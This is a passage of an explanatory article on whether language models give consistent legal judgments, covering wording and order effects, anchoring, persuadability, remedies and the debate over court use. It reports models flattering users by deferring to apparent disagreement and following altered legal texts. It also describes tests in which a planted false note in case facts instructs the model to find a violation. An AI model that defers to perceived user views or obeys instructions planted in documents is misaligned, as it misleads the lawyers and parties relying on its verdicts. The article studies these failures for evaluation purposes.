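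An average can also hide a model's sensitivity to something that should not affect its answer. In an earlier run, GPT-4o followed the law in 90 percent of its answers. All 21 of its errors came in South Dakota cases where the correct answer was Kansas law, which caps damages. In seven of the 21, its explanation mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. Most of the other errors had a more ordinary cause. In 12 of the 21, the explanation relied on where the driver lived after the accident instead of where the driver lived when it happened.

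### Swapping the law while keeping the facts

A model can name the right law in its explanation without having relied on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the law they asked about. In their main test, open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters read the facts of human-rights cases and decided whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The models then decided whether the same facts violated Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment.

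The researchers compared this swap with two changes that should not matter: a paraphrase of the question, and a false "registry note" in the case facts containing an instruction to find a violation.

| Model | Verdict changed after swapping the article | After rewording the question | After adding the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
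| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 13.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.0% | 13.8% | 27.6% |

All five models changed more verdicts after the swap than after the paraphrase, so they were responding to more than wording. But each model judged only 30 cases, so one changed verdict moves a model's rate by more than three percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the share of verdicts Qwen3 14B changed after the swap runs from 13.8 to 48.3 percent, and its lower end is as low as the model's rate for paraphrases.

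A higher figure in the first column isn't necessarily better, because facts that violate neither article should get "no" both times. The sample contained 15 cases with a violation and 15 without. If the violations were all of Article 8 and none of Article 3, a perfect model would change its verdict in half of the cases. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in more than half, but only 69.0 percent of its Article 8 verdicts were correct. Qwen3 8B changed its verdict in a third, and 88.9 percent of its verdicts were correct.

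For a fairer measure, Sadhu and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the correct answers to the two questions differed. In a similar test on confidentiality agreements, 12 of the 30 contracts met this condition. Six models should have changed their answers on all 12 but did so on only six to eight (50 to 67 percent). Across all 30 contracts they changed 13 to 15 answers (43 to 50 percent), so they must also have changed roughly five to nine of the 18 answers that should have stayed the same.

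Across the study, the models named the correct legal authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers, as the prompt required. A lawyer who sees the right article in an explanation therefore can't assume the verdict depended on it. Changing the article and asking again is a better check.

### Following a legal text that is false

A model that responds to the legal text it is given will also respond to a false version of that text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered the questions without documents, with the true texts, and with texts containing subtle changes to details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between the acts.

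| Model | No documents | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The questions had four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Three of these models scored well below that with the altered texts, which suggests that the changes led them to particular wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B was misled least by the altered texts, but it also gained the least from the true ones.

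Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the models trust authoritative-looking sources too much. The instructions allowed a model to disregard a text that seemed misleading, but a careful reader who trusts a text should also change the answer when the text changes the date on which a regulation expires. GPT-4o did much the same in the war crimes appeal when it followed whichever precedent it received. That counted as correct, but both of those precedents were real. These results are therefore strong evidence that the models use the texts they receive, and weaker evidence that they reason badly about them. A lawyer should check that a source is genuine and current before giving it to a model.

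In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash normally scored 87.3 percent on general law questions. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct", its score fell to 51.8 percent. When they deleted the question and left only the options, it still picked the right one 65.4 percent of the time. Its answers to many of these questions may therefore have depended very little on the questions themselves.

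### Persuadability

Good arguments should be able to change a judge's mind, but a judge shouldn't side with whichever party has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis measure this with pairs of AI advocates who argue the same hard cases. Each advocate appears at random on either side, so the merits should favour neither in the long run. If the advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n trials, the judging model's persuadability is:

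persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

A score of 0 means the two advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. If one won 75 percent of the trials, the score is 0.25.

A low score can come from independent judgment or from random answering. Suppose a judge sides with the stronger advocate 80 percent of the time, which gives a score of 0.30. If the same judge decided two-thirds of the cases by coin toss, the stronger advocate would win only 60 percent of the time. The score would fall to 0.10, making the judge look more independent even though its decisions had become much worse.

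To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion. A model first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the other side. In one version it saw only the facts and the argument, and in the other it also saw its earlier decision.

| Judging model | Persuadability, most unequal advocates | Changed verdict, starting afresh | Changed verdict, earlier decision visible |
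|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.13 | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.17 | 7% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.22 | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.22 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.23 | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.40 | 76% | 59% |

GPT-5-nano and Gemini both have low persuadability, but one-sided arguments changed most of GPT-5-nano's verdicts and very few of Gemini's (the one-sided tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro). GPT-5-nano seems to accept almost any single argument and to be poor at identifying the better of two. This fits the finding that it names a different winner in more than half of the trials when the parties swap places.

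Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when it could see its earlier decision. The argument was equally good in both cases, so this looks like deference to a user who seems to disagree. A lawyer who wants to test a model's conclusion with a counterargument would do better to start a new conversation.

Some evidence also suggests that the models respond to legal substance. Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates argue against a copy of itself that had not seen the arguments from the real case. The copy that had seen them won more often in all eight match-ups, which would rarely happen by chance, though the margins were small.

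### Better and worse criminal records

In a hard case, a relevant change may be too small to reverse the verdict, but the tester often knows which verdict it should make more likely. The 2023 bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues relied on this, since a worse criminal record should never make release more likely. For each suspect, they created five versions with a better record and five with a worse one, for example by adding earlier crimes or turning a minor charge into a serious one.

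Most of GPT-3.5-turbo's 78 failures involved an answer of "undecided". Only ten were direct reversals between "yes" and "no", and in only three of those did a worse record change a refusal to a release. The model is several generations old, so the method is now more interesting than the numbers.

A model that denied bail to everyone would pass this test too. The tester should therefore add some pairs that differ enough to change the right answer, such as a first-time shoplifter and a suspect with a long record of violence. If the model gives probabilities, the tester can also check whether the chance of release falls as the record gets worse, even where the final answer stays the same.

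### Choosing between two models

Suppose a law firm wants a model to reassess its advice whenever someone edits a contract. Model A changes its advice after 2 percent of irrelevant edits and 40 percent of relevant ones. Model B changes its advice after 8 percent of irrelevant edits and 90 percent of relevant ones, so A would rank higher if the firm compared the models only on stability.

| Relevant edits among 1,000 | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
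|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 unjustified changes + 60 missed = 78 | 72 unjustified changes + 10 missed = 82 |
| 200 | 16 unjustified changes + 120 missed = 136 | 64 unjustified changes + 20 missed = 84 |

The models make about the same number of errors when a tenth of the edits matter, and B makes far fewer when a fifth do. Some errors are also more serious than others. A lawyer may need ten minutes to dismiss an unjustified change, but a missed change to a deadline could cause the client to lose the claim. B is probably the better choice for this firm in both cases, even though it changes its advice after four times as many irrelevant edits.

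## Reducing the effects of wording and order

If a law firm's model changes its advice when a question is worded differently, the firm can add instructions, rewrite the question, combine several answers or train the model. Any of these can make the answers agree more often, but may also make the model consistently wrong or stop it from responding to facts that matter.

### Telling the model to be careful

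The easiest remedy is to add an instruction of a sentence or two to the prompt. Bessis and colleagues tried three instructions in their guilt-rating experiment, with 720 trials per instruction for each model. In one, they told the model to act as an impartial legal expert. In another, they told it to take its time and reason carefully, and in the third they also told it to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. The table shows how each instruction changed the order effect, in points on the ten-point guilt scale.

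| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Careful reasoning | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Ready to justify | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Without these instructions, the order effect averaged about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Only two of the changes are too large to attribute to chance. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's effect by 0.32 points, or about a fifth, and the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. An office that relies on an instruction should retest it whenever the model changes.

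The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning. Bessis and colleagues excluded written reasoning on purpose because it would have interfered with their test of early ratings. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested written reasoning, but not on legal questions. Five models had to choose the better response in each of 200 pairs, where one response was clearly better and the other was superficially appealing. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the choice raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74 to 87 percent and the other models' accuracy by 0 to 4 percentage points.

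A warning about the specific problem seems to work better than a general call for care. Zhang and colleagues told three models to work out both the chance of success and the chance of failure, and to ignore which one the user had mentioned. They tested this on conversational versions of 32 gain-loss scenarios, eight of them legal. With the warning, the recommendation changed in 22.8 percent of comparisons, down from 34.2 percent without it. That is still about three times the 7.1 percent found when the same version was repeated. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" rose from 6 to 18 out of 1,152, too few to show that the warning caused the increase.

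### Remedies for anchoring

Huang and colleagues tested remedies for anchoring on two small models, using their general estimation questions. The table shows how often each model was anchored when it first had to compare the answer with the anchor, and when the question began with a stray number.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B, comparison | Llama 3.1 8B, stray | Qwen2.5 7B, comparison | Qwen2.5 7B, stray |
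|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| "Think carefully" | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| A second attempt | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Setting a standard first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |
| Further training on unbiased answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |

With at most 60 comparison questions and 40 questions with stray numbers, a difference of a few percentage points means little. The clearest improvement came from telling models to set a standard for judging the question before answering, which halved Llama's anchoring rate on comparison questions. But this instruction didn't reduce anchoring by stray numbers, and Qwen's rate on those questions rose from 35 to 50 percent. Adding background knowledge more than doubled Llama's rate on stray-number questions, possibly because the added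 facts contained more numbers.

The simplest remedy for an irrelevant number, such as a file reference, is to delete it. The same applies to an earlier reviewer's score when the office wants an independent second opinion. The sum claimed or last year's budget may carry useful information, so deletion won't work there. Instead, the prompt can state where the figure came from and what it is evidence of.

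### Making the model consider the opposite wording

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model consider a question in two opposite framings before giving its final answer. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating the two versions alike, and revises its answer. This requires no training but takes four model calls per question instead of one.

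The tests covered eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were about social stereotypes and decisions about people, and none tested legal judgment. On BBQ, the main question set, the method cut the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92 percent on average. The gains were smaller on other sets. On a test of harmful replies, the difference for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

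The BBQ result may not carry over to legal advice. The questions left out the deciding information, so the correct answer was always "Unknown". A method that made a model answer "Unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. Similarly, a model could answer "uncertain" to a legal question under every wording, even when the evidence is strong. An office could check for this by including some disputes with a clear answer in its tests.

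Revision also leaves the first answer in the conversation, where it may influence the final one. In Huang and colleagues' test, a second attempt raised Qwen's overall anchoring rate from 40 to 48 percent.

### Putting the question in a standard form

Another approach is to convert every version of a question into one standard wording, called a canonical form, before giving it to the model. Zhang and colleagues converted both the gain and the loss version into the same sentence, which stated the chance of a good outcome (60 percent, for example) and then the chance of not getting one (40 percent).

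The recommendation then changed in 6.7 percent of comparisons, about the same as the repeat baseline. The two versions were now identical, so any remaining difference was ordinary variation between runs. The average difference in risk scores also fell, from 0.36 points to almost zero.

The result shows that conversion works when a program knows exactly which sentence to replace. A real client might write "my last lawyer thought we'd probably lose", which gives no percentage, or might mention several probabilities in different places. Such messages need interpreting, and using a model to do this requires an extra call and may introduce new mistakes.

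A standard form can also bias the answers. Zhang and colleagues' sentence always puts the good outcome first. If that makes models more optimistic, every user will get the same overly optimistic advice, and a consistency check won't detect the problem. A tester could look for this bias by reversing the two halves of the sentence and comparing the answers.

### A neutral fact sheet for a dispute

The same idea could extend to a whole dispute, though it would need testing. For the collapsed roof, a fact sheet could contain:

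- the undisputed facts in date order, such as the storm, the collapse and the date of the claim;
- each disputed fact, with both sides' versions and the evidence for each;
- the policy's exact words, not a summary of them;
- who has to prove what, and to what standard;
- each sum of money, with its source and purpose.

Deciding what counts as neutral is the hard part. "The roof collapsed after the storm" may suggest that the storm was the cause, while "the roof collapsed on 4 March" leaves out how close together the two events were. In a lawsuit, the parties could agree on the sheet, as they already do with agreed statements of facts, and put any wording they can't agree on in the disputed part. That works less well when one side has no lawyer and may not notice what the other side's wording implies. In that case, a court official could draft the sheet and let both sides object.

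A policy question may have no opposing party to object to what the model is told. An official who drafts an information sheet for a model on a congestion charge chooses whether to list the charge's effect on low-paid workers. Publishing the sheet, or showing it to the people affected before the model receives it, would give them a chance to add what is missing.

If a model drafts the sheet, wording may still affect the answer by changing what goes on the sheet. Two descriptions of the same dispute could produce different sheets, so a tester should convert both and compare the results line by line. Removing emotional language can also remove facts. For example, a tenant's furious account of a lockout may be the only place that mentions the children inside.

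A fixed order of evidence has a similar weakness, because it makes ratings more consistent but not necessarily correct. If the exonerating evidence always came last, GPT-4o would give similar defendants more similar ratings, but it would rate all of them as less guilty than if that evidence came first.

### Averaging two orders

Running the case in both orders and averaging the scores avoids having to choose one. Let m be the amount by which the merits favour the owner of the roof over the insurer, and suppose that going first adds b to either party's side. The model's scores for the owner are then:

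owner first: m + b

insurer first: m − b

average: m

The bias cancels exactly, whatever its size. But now suppose that the benefit of going first depends on the argument, so the owner's argument gains b₁ from first place and the insurer's gains b₂:

owner first: m + b₁

insurer first: m − b₂

average: m + (b₁ − b₂) / 2

The average equals m only if the two arguments gain equally. Suppose the merits favour the insurer by 1 point, so m is −1, while b₁ is 5 and b₂ is 1. The two scores are then 4 and −2, and their average of 1 wrongly favours the owner.

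We can't detect this error from the scores alone, because the model would also produce scores of 4 and −2 if the merits favoured the owner by 1 point and each argument gained 3 from going first. Two scores aren't enough to determine three unknown quantities. Making the arguments similar in length and format might bring b₁ and b₂ closer together, but it can't guarantee that they are equal.

The scale used for averaging also matters. Suppose the merits give the owner a 90 percent chance of winning, or odds of 9 to 1, and going first multiplies a party's odds by 3. The owner's odds are then 27 to 1 when going first and 3 to 1 when going second, or probabilities of 96 and 75 percent. These average 86 percent, not 90. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would give 90 percent, because on that scale the bias adds the same amount in one order as it subtracts in the other.

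Testing every order takes only two runs when there are two parties, but ten exhibits have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so an office would have to test a random sample of them.

### Accepting a verdict only if both orders agree

A stricter rule is to accept a verdict only if the same party wins in both orders, and to send every other case to a person. Let p be the chance that the model names the owner when the owner goes first, and q the chance when the owner goes second. The share of cases sent to a person is:

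p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose an insurer's complaints office has 1,000 claims. 800 are clear, and in those the model names the right party 99 percent of the time, whichever party is presented first. In the other 200, the merits are evenly balanced, and the model names the party presented first 70 percent of the time.

| Type of claim | Number | Sent to a person | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 16 | 784 |
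| Evenly balanced | 200 | 116 | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 132 | 868 |

The rule finds the difficult claims fairly well, since 116 of the 132 claims sent to a person are evenly balanced. But 84 balanced claims still pass, and which party wins each of them is random. Agreement between two runs therefore doesn't show that a claim is clear.

The rule would have sent between 112 and 578 of every 1,000 appeal cases that Suttle and Lillis tested to a person, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, even though it had almost no position bias for averaging to remove. It passed the test in 42 percent of cases, while a coin toss would pass in half.

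In general tests of models that grade texts, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that the models kept their verdict after the two texts swapped places in an average of only 64.8 percent of comparisons. A person would have to settle the other 35.2 percent.

Soumik tested a version of the rule that recorded a tie when the two orders disagreed. On 400 ordinary pairs of responses, this raised agreement with human choices by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On the 200 pairs with a clearly better response, it turned correct verdicts into ties, which lowered accuracy for all five models. The largest drop was 11.1 points, for GPT-4o. An office that sends ties to a person would lose time in those cases, but it wouldn't have to accept a wrong answer.

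Changing the prompt can reduce ties. When Soumik required both step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on the ordinary pairs fell from 32.8 to 12.5 percent, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8 to 69.5 percent. But the same prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the clear-cut pairs from 66.5 percent, with a single plain question, to 53.5 percent.

### Voting across many wordings

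Voting reduces random variation, but it also reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often. When that answer is wrong, voting makes the result look more reliable while making it less accurate. If a model gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority of five independent runs will be wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 21 runs 83 percent.

Voting across paraphrases can also fail because the wordings may share a fault. On Purushothama and colleagues' nine insurance questions, a model that ignored the case and always answered "yes" or the same letter would favour one party five times and the other four, so a majority vote would still produce a winner. The wordings should be balanced so that "yes" favours each party equally often.

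A model can give the same answer to most wordings of a question and still be wrong. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, on general language tasks, using between 4 and 15 wordings of each question. More than half of the wordings produced the same answer on 93.9 percent of the questions. But those majority answers scored only 59.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

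### Training a model to be consistent

Hejabi and colleagues went on to use these majority answers to train the model, so their method needs no known correct answers. It has three steps:

1. The model answers every wording of a question. If no answer wins more than half of the wordings, the method skips the question.
2. Training raises the probability of the majority answer under every wording.
3. Training also moves the probabilities for dissenting or less confident wordings towards those for the wordings that most confidently gave the majority answer.

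Across 11 sets of questions, agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9 points. The first two steps alone achieved almost as much. In a similar Llama model, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. When the researchers trained Qwen on one set and tested it on another, agreement still rose in 64 of 80 combinations.

The main danger is that training can make a model more consistent but less accurate. This happened to Llama on WiC, a set of questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After training, Llama's agreement on this set rose from 59.5 to 65.1 percent, while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. None of the 11 sets concerned law, but WiC is perhaps the closest to a dispute over the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" or "accessory", so this result is a bad sign for legal interpretation.

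A legal version would also need carefully checked paraphrases. If the training data treated "Has the owner proved that the storm caused the collapse?" and "Has the insurer proved that it did not?" as the same question, the model would learn to ignore the burden of proof. Adding pairs of questions whose answers should differ would help prevent this.

Consistency training doesn't raise the cost of answering later questions, but it requires access to the model's parameters and a new round of testing. Most offices that use a commercial model can't do it themselves, but they can ask the supplier whether the training included changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that shouldn't.

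### A check before relying on an answer

An office can combine the more useful remedies into one check. For the roof claim, it would work like this:

1. **Prepare the file.** Write a fact sheet, state the burden and standard of proof, give any probability both ways, and delete file numbers and earlier assessments. Ask a lawyer who hasn't seen any of the model's answers to approve it.
2. **Write four equivalent versions.** Put the owner's case first in two and the insurer's first in two. For each order, ask once whether the claim should succeed and once whether it should fail, so that "yes" doesn't always favour the same party.
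3. **Write two control versions.** In one, add a video of the wind tearing off a sound roof, so the owner should win. In the other, the roof collapses the day before the storm, so the insurer should win.
4. **Run each of the six versions five times.** Start a new conversation each time, supply the whole file at once, ask for reasons before the verdict and allow "uncertain" as an answer. This gives 30 answers.
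5. **Read the controls first, then compare the other 20 answers.**

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Either control gets the wrong answer | Do not use the model for this question, however consistent it is |
| Answers to the same version differ | Treat the case as close and read the reasons on both sides |
| The winner depends on which side goes first | Have a person decide without seeing the verdicts |
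| The winner depends on the wording | Look for an ambiguity, correct it and run the check again |
| All 20 answers agree and both controls are right | Treat the answer as one opinion, and check its facts and law |

A model that always favours one side would fail one of the two controls. But both controls are easy cases, so passing them doesn't show that a model can weigh the two engineers' reports correctly.

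Each of Soumik's comparisons used two model calls and cost about 0.1 to 1.5 cents, although a legal file would be longer and cost more. The larger expense is usually the lawyer's time preparing and checking the versions of the question, which is hard to justify for a small claim. An office with many similar claims could instead test a sample of past files and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or someone edits the standard prompt. It should keep every answer, including the ones it rejects, so that nobody can run the question 30 times and show a court only the most favourable result.

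## Comparison with human judges, and the dispute over use in court

People who favour using models in court argue that critics compare them with an ideal judge. Critics test a model by giving it the same file several times with the parties in a different order, but nobody tests a judge this way before accepting the judgment. Real judges are inconsistent too, so supporters argue that a flawed model could still be an improvement.

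### How much human judges vary

*Generative Gap Filling* cites some of the evidence that factors unrelated to a case can affect human judges' decisions. In one study, Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Another study found that judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often after a meal break, though critics attributed much of that pattern to the order of the cases.

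In an experiment, 31 federal judges decided the war crimes appeal that *Judge AI* later gave to GPT-4o. Changing the defendant's character moved the share who upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, though with so few judges the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 80 points. Students in the same experiment disregarded the defendant's character, as GPT-4o did, so not all people share this weakness.

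*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. All of them chose sentences in two fictional cases involving rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model was closer to it than the judges themselves were. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

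The lower variation is a real advantage, but the claim about accuracy is weaker, because any decision-maker that is consistent and roughly typical would score well on this benchmark. Suppose judges' sentences for a crime average 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. If the sentences follow a bell curve, a judge is typically 4.8 months from the average. A model that always gives 27 months is only 3 months from the average, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, even though it is too harsh every time by the same standard. Courts could also get more consistent sentences by averaging those of nine judges, which would reduce the typical distance to 1.6 months but cost much more.

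Arbel and Hoffman go further, saying that people disagree with each other much more than models do. Their hidden-term experiment supports this, since different models mostly gave the same answers. Their other evidence, from Jonathan Choi's data on everyday questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, is weaker. Models and people were about equally far from the human average: 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points for the three models and 21 to 23 for a typical person. The comparison also measures how far models are from typical human opinion, not how far they are from each other.

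### Repeatable answers and stable answers

"Consistency" can refer to several comparisons, each of which has a version for people and one for models.

| What the tester compares | With people | With models |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker's repeated answers | Give a judge the same file again after a long gap | Run the same prompt again |
| Different decision-makers | Give several judges the same file | Give several models the same prompt |
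| Different wordings | Give similar groups of judges different versions | Give one model both versions |

The spread among 123 judges belongs in the second row, and repeated answers from one model belong in the first. We expect the model's answers to vary less, just as one judge's answers would probably vary less than those of 123 judges. Neither kind of variation shows the effect of rewording the case.

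The trampoline example shows that an answer can be reproducible and still be sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Waldon and colleagues used a low temperature and fixed the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so that anyone could reproduce their outputs exactly. Adding one short question still reversed the answer.

Arbel and Hoffman found a milder version of the same problem in their own work. For 145 contracts, they asked models whether one party should win a dispute and, in a separate session, whether the other party should. The answers were consistent about 85 percent of the time. Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs, but a court that asked only one of the questions would not know that the other could produce a conflicting answer.

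### Three cases in which judges consulted ChatGPT

In a December 2025 survey that *Generative Gap Filling* cites, 61.6 percent of the US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. A few judges have described their use of AI in published opinions, and *Generative Misinterpretation* examines those opinions in detail.

The best-known example is Judge Newsom's separate opinion in *Snell*. He asked ChatGPT to define "landscaping", then asked both ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. Both said it did. He wanted to persuade judges to consider chatbots as one source among several on ordinary meaning.

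Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein put the same two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. In their test, chance differences in the wording of the first reply influenced the second. The odds of "yes" to "no" rose by 40 percent if the definition listed two man-made features, such as fences and paths, and fell by 30 percent if it repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning". Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert report in The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?* that they asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times, "not in the traditional sense" 18 times and "yes, under certain conditions" 14 times.

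In *Deleon*, the case for which Newsom collected 30 chatbot definitions of "physically restrained", the defendant pointed a gun at a cashier, took the money and left within about a minute. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The chatbots' definitions do not seem to fit a robber who never touched the cashier. As in *Snell*, they did not determine the result, because the court followed its earlier decisions and applied the increase.

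Newsom compared the small differences between the 30 answers to the variation that a survey of ordinary speakers would find. Lee and Egbert object that each chatbot relies on one model with one set of training data, so its repeated answers are still one opinion. They are right about the statistics. The 30 answers came from three chatbots, so they are closer to three opinions than to 30. Running each model more times gives a better estimate of what it tends to answer, but doesn't add new speakers of English.

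In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia's highest court overturned Nina Ross's conviction for animal cruelty. She had left a dog in a car on a hot day, and the majority found too little evidence that this would harm it. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that the danger is common knowledge. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F would be harmful, and it answered with a clear "yes". Because the court had reversed a conviction in an earlier case about a dog in the cold, he also asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25°F. That answer amounted to "it depends".

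Deahl acknowledged that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge, but treated its answers as some evidence of it. The majority cited its own ChatGPT query, and a third judge wrote separately about the risks of judges using AI. Deahl's two questions differ in temperature, but also in that only one names a breed, so a better comparison would have named the same breed in both.

### What the critics object to

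Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that a method of interpretation must give reliable results, and that there must be a good reason to think those results measure legal meaning. For example, a rule that the party with the longer name always wins would meet only the first requirement.

Waldon and colleagues advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal term means. A model learns partly from people's statements about language, including mistaken ones on internet forums, and its own statements about language may not match the patterns in ordinary usage. For example, it might assign a very low probability to a phrase that describes trampoline work as "landscaping", yet answer "yes" when asked whether the word fits. The researchers do think models can help find arguments that a judge has overlooked, because the judge can assess each argument without relying on the model's authority.

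In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) raise a more basic objection, that deciding whether a rule should apply in a particular case involves values. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, a dictionary definition of "vehicle" may cover a baby stroller, but few people would think the rule applied to one. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, yet someone still has to decide whether the ban should stop it. Pruss and Allen also argue that even a model that accurately predicted most people's reading would not make a court's ruling more democratic.

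Testing a model with different wordings cannot answer that objection, which would apply even if the model's answers never changed with the wording. The objection is strongest for statutes, which bind people who never agreed to any method of interpretation, and weaker for contracts, where the parties can choose how a court should read their agreement.

### What the defenders propose

Some defenders want models to decide whole cases. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs from a term of US Supreme Court cases and reported that it reached the Court's result in all but ten. In those ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. But a model can argue persuasively for either side, so a persuasive analysis is poor evidence that it chose the right one.

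Arbel and Hoffman have a more modest proposal, in which each party may offer a model's output as evidence and a human judge decides. They propose several conditions:

- The party discloses the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, as well as whether the model could search the web.
- The other side can run its own query with a different prompt or model.
- The judge can require tests of how much the answer changes, or appoint a neutral expert.
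- Courts severely punish anyone who fabricates or manipulates an output.

The two groups disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein accept that parties may offer model outputs as evidence, because the opposing party can challenge them. Both groups worry more about a judge privately consulting a model about a particular case. Arbel and Hoffman compare this to commissioning an expert report that neither party can question, and say the judge should tell the parties beforehand.

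The critics also accept models for routine tasks where their accuracy can be tested in advance. For example, a court could test a tool that finds invalid clauses in rental agreements on agreements that people have already reviewed, then keep monitoring its accuracy. A court can't test a model's reading of a disputed term this way, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

Arbel and Hoffman's conditions are proposals and do not bind any court. An existing US rule may serve some of the same purposes, since federal courts require expert testimony to be "the product of reliable principles and methods". The rule doesn't specify a test of whether a model's answer changes when the question is reworded, but a judge could reasonably ask for one before admitting the answer. Trademark cases offer a precedent, since experts who survey consumers in these cases have to plan the wording and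 order of their questions and include control questions, and the opposing side often attacks those choices.

### The same bias in every case

Answers that vary little can still be consistently wrong. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models on real court cases, therefore measures inconsistency and bias separately. A model is inconsistent if changing a characteristic in the case changes the sentence it gives, and biased if those changes systematically go one way. The study also compares the models' sentences with the real ones to see whether the models are less accurate for cases with certain characteristics.

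In the sentencing example above, the model gave 27 months when the judges' average was 24. If a whole court system used it for 1,000 similar defendants, they would serve an extra 3,000 months in total, or 250 years. Individual judges' errors would largely cancel out in the total, although a defendant sentenced to 36 months would still serve 12 months more than the average. Appeal judges may also disagree with an unusually harsh sentence, but an appeal court that relied on the same model would probably repeat the error.

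Consulting several models helps less than it might seem to. Arbel and Hoffman had six models each predict a hidden term in 119 recent contracts, and the models were wrong 13 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, the chance of finding even one contract that all six got wrong would be less than 1 in 1,000. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of those they chose the same wrong answer. A model-assisted review found that each of the five reversed a usual commercial or legal default, so several models can share the same weakness with unusual terms.

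Human judges can share biases too, and those biases may be harder to measure and correct. A tester can run a model on thousands of matched cases and estimate its bias quite precisely. If the developer finds a correction that works, it applies everywhere at once, whereas a court system would have to retrain or replace many judges.

### Searching for a favourable wording

Arbel and Hoffman argue that Choi's test of 2,000 paraphrases looks less alarming if we count changed verdicts. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 1.8 percent of the paraphrases in one contract dispute, at most 3.0 percent in another and 2 to 9 percent in a third. In the other two disputes, it changed on 28 to 52 percent and 31 to 47 percent. All five disputes came from hard appellate litigation, so routine cases may be more stable.

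A low rate is reassuring if a judge picks one sensible wording in good faith. It is much less reassuring if a lawyer can try many wordings and file the best result. If a share f of wordings favours the client, the chance of finding at least one in k random attempts is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

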